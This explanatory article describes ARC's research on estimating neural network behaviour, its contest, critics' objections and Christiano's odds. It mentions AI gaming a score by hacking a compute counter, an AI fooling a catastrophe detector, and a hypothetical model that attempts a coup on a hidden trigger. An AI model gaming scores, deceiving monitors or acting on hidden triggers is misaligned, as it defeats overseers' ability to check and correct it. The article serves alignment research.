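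ARC can estimate the accuracy of one 32-parameter model roughly as well as sampling can, and thinks it more or less understands that model, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It hasn't managed this for a 432-parameter model that takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. In this second model, ARC's researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that leave out one position when they compute a maximum. They used the idea to build an even larger model by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they still couldn't turn what they knew about the trained model into an adequate estimate of its accuracy.

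One reader of the AlgZoo post described in some detail how groups of neurons in this model seem to work. Someone replied by asking whether the reader could deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Most people would say the reader had explained a lot, but ARC wants an estimate that would still be right if the model behaved differently on inputs nobody had tried.

ARC says that matching sampling on the 432-parameter model would be a major breakthrough. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August 2026, Hilton still described this target as surprisingly difficult for models of this size. A language model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger.

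| Problem | What is random | What is trained or worst-case | Result against sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare outputs of small language models | Inputs | All weights | Beats plain sampling, loses to importance sampling |
| Halfspaces and random formulas | Everything | Nothing | Roughly matches or beats it |
| Permanents of 0s and 1s | Everything | Nothing | Behind |
| Wide MLPs with 2 or 4 hidden layers | Inputs and weights | Nothing | Beats it |
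| MLPs of width 256 with 8 hidden layers | Inputs and weights | Nothing | Loses at the highest order tested |
| Two-layer network | Inputs and first-layer weights | Second-layer weights | Partial progress on paper |
| AlgZoo model, 32 parameters | Inputs | All weights | Roughly matches it |
| AlgZoo model, 432 parameters | Inputs | All weights | No adequate estimate |

### The parts nobody can spell out yet

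To move from random networks to trained ones, ARC needs a general way to turn structure into advice, but it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case. Mike Winer writes in ARC's 2026 overview that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The overview was still the newest post on ARC's blog on 12 November 2026.

The catastrophe detector is another problem, because a model smarter than the detector might fool it, just as the SmartVault's AI might fool the camera. A perfect estimator would then measure how often the detector flags a catastrophe, which isn't the same as how often catastrophes happen.

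ARC's proposed answer is mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would get an explanation of why the detector normally finds nothing wrong, then flag any case where it does so for a different reason. For example, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in the room. If it shows a diamond because somebody has hacked it, the explanation no longer fits, even though the picture looks the same.

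This would solve eliciting latent knowledge, or come close. But Winer says nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Winer "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can spell it out either. Many of them remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside for now.

Christiano has suggested a partial way around this, which is to ask the estimator what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems at the most damning moment and investigated thoroughly. He thinks reliable answers to questions like this would provide most of what ARC wants, though the approach would be far from foolproof. It would also require solving the core difficulties of alignment.

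### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. One of his objections concerns facts that a network has learned from the world. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, and studying its weights will not explain why Obama became president. ARC would have to accept such facts without explanation. But if it also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked" as one, it will have left unexplained the behaviour it was worried about.

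Matolcsi also thought that searching for explanations could waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects these facts. An algorithm that looks for the best explanation might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never examine whether the model is deceptive.

An ARC researcher first replied that a method for explaining neural networks would probably be useful even if these issues weren't resolved. After more thought, the researcher conceded that ARC couldn't avoid the problem of learned facts in any realistic alignment application.

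Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026, saying that ARC now expects to explain everything in a system that consists purely of computation. For example, it should be possible to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. Learned facts matter only where the data comes from an unknown source, and there ARC would look for the simplest set of facts that accounts for the model's performance. That set could include a simple fact like "Obama follows Barack", but "this model always behaves nicely" wouldn't qualify because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

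This position is much clearer and makes ARC's plan easier to refute. But the planned method doesn't exist, and Christiano says dealing with real data isn't ARC's main focus. Matolcsi thanked him for the update and said he was no longer familiar enough with the work to respond in detail.

His other objections are about rare events. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. An estimator could multiply the three probabilities, as in ARC's example. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue, and that connection exists in the world rather than in the model. ARC answers that an estimator only needs as much information about such connections as the model contains. Matolcsi still couldn't explain what that meant after a year at ARC.

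He also describes a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the very large number from the debate example, and then attempts a coup. Nobody can include the factors in a test today, so even an excellent estimator would give a tiny probability of disaster, and training against such a small probability probably wouldn't remove the behavior. ARC accepts that this is a problem and wants to be able to describe situations that nobody can yet produce, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

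At the time, he could point out that importance sampling had done better than ARC's estimators in ARC's main experiment on rare events. The results for random networks weaken that criticism, because ARC's method clearly beats the alternatives it was tested against on those networks. They don't answer his objections about learned facts or hidden triggers, since a random network has neither.

### Letting other people and AIs help

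People can work towards a precise target without sharing ARC's sense of what is plausible. Winer says work on the MSP is easy to divide among academics. One could extend the MLP results to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and another could work on a problem from physics. The work on real data still requires too much background to hand out this way.

ARC tested this in 2026 with its White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it ran with the contest platform AIcrowd. Contestants wrote programs that read the weights of a random MLP and estimated the average output of each neuron in its last layer. Every network had 256 neurons per layer. *predicting a network without running*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, reports that the warm-up round used 8 layers and the next round used 32. ARC was asking for help with deep networks because existing methods break down in them.

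For each network, the score is the mean squared error multiplied by max(0.5, C/B), where C is the amount of computation the program used and B is the budget. Lower scores are better. If a program that simply runs the network on random inputs uses half the budget instead of all of it, its squared error doubles but the multiplier halves, so the score stays the same. Contestants need a better method to improve on that score. If a program exceeds the budget, its answers are replaced with zeros. The final ranking uses new, unseen networks.

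The prizes for the two main phases came to at least $150,000. AIcrowd planned to split the final phase's $100,000 into $80,000 for the best scores and $20,000 for the idea that most advanced ARC's research. It scheduled the results for 1 October 2026.

The published write-ups show that people with no connection to ARC could make serious attempts. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, a contestant using the name skibidi toilet (2026) used the fact that doubling all the inputs of these networks doubles the outputs, so the program only has to average over directions. It does this by cubature, which estimates an average from carefully chosen points. That seems closer to sampling than to the mechanistic methods ARC expects to win. The rules allow any method, because ARC wants whichever works best.

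Judging was also far simpler than in ARC's 2022 contest. But the score measures only how well a program estimates random networks. One person who entered the warm-up round said they would be much more motivated by trained networks, where different techniques should work.

The Alignment Research Center also saw the contest as a way to find out how much AI models could contribute. It encouraged contestants to use them because some of its core problems now consist of improving a well-defined score. Christiano was hiring someone to lead the automation of ARC's research. The early evidence from contestants is mixed. One contestant listed 69 research directions that had failed, and recalled that one of the AI models they used had produced no significant improvements on its own.

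Anthropic also chose tasks with measurable success for its 2026 work on automated alignment researchers. The AI proofs of 2026 had an even clearer test, because a computer can often check whether a proof is right. Parts of ARC's programme now suit this kind of work. An AI could try to beat sampling on a particular type of network, or to refute the no-coincidence conjecture. Mechanistic anomaly detection would be much harder to give to an AI, because nobody can say what a solution would have to prove.

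ARC warned contestants that the program that counts their computation is easy to hack, for example by changing the counts in memory. An AI trying only to raise its contest score could do this, much as OpenAI's agents targeted their scorer. ARC also isn't sure it will learn anything general from a winning program written mostly by AI.

### Christiano's odds

In mid-2026, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, make this work for models trained on real data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't.

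He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist. His main doubt is whether finding them is practical. ARC is betting that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than training it, and he puts the chance of that below 50%. The AlgZoo results are a reason for caution, since a model with 432 parameters is easy to train but ARC has not yet managed to explain it.

Even so, he thinks the work is worth doing. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the single most promising backup plan. Including smaller benefits, he thought ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

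He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months, because ARC is now making a specific technical bet that results can refute.

Christiano doesn't want most alignment researchers to follow ARC. He later said his 2016 essay had focused too much on new methods and that he had underrated scientific understanding. He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go to building this understanding, with a little effort going to the most promising fundamentally new methods.
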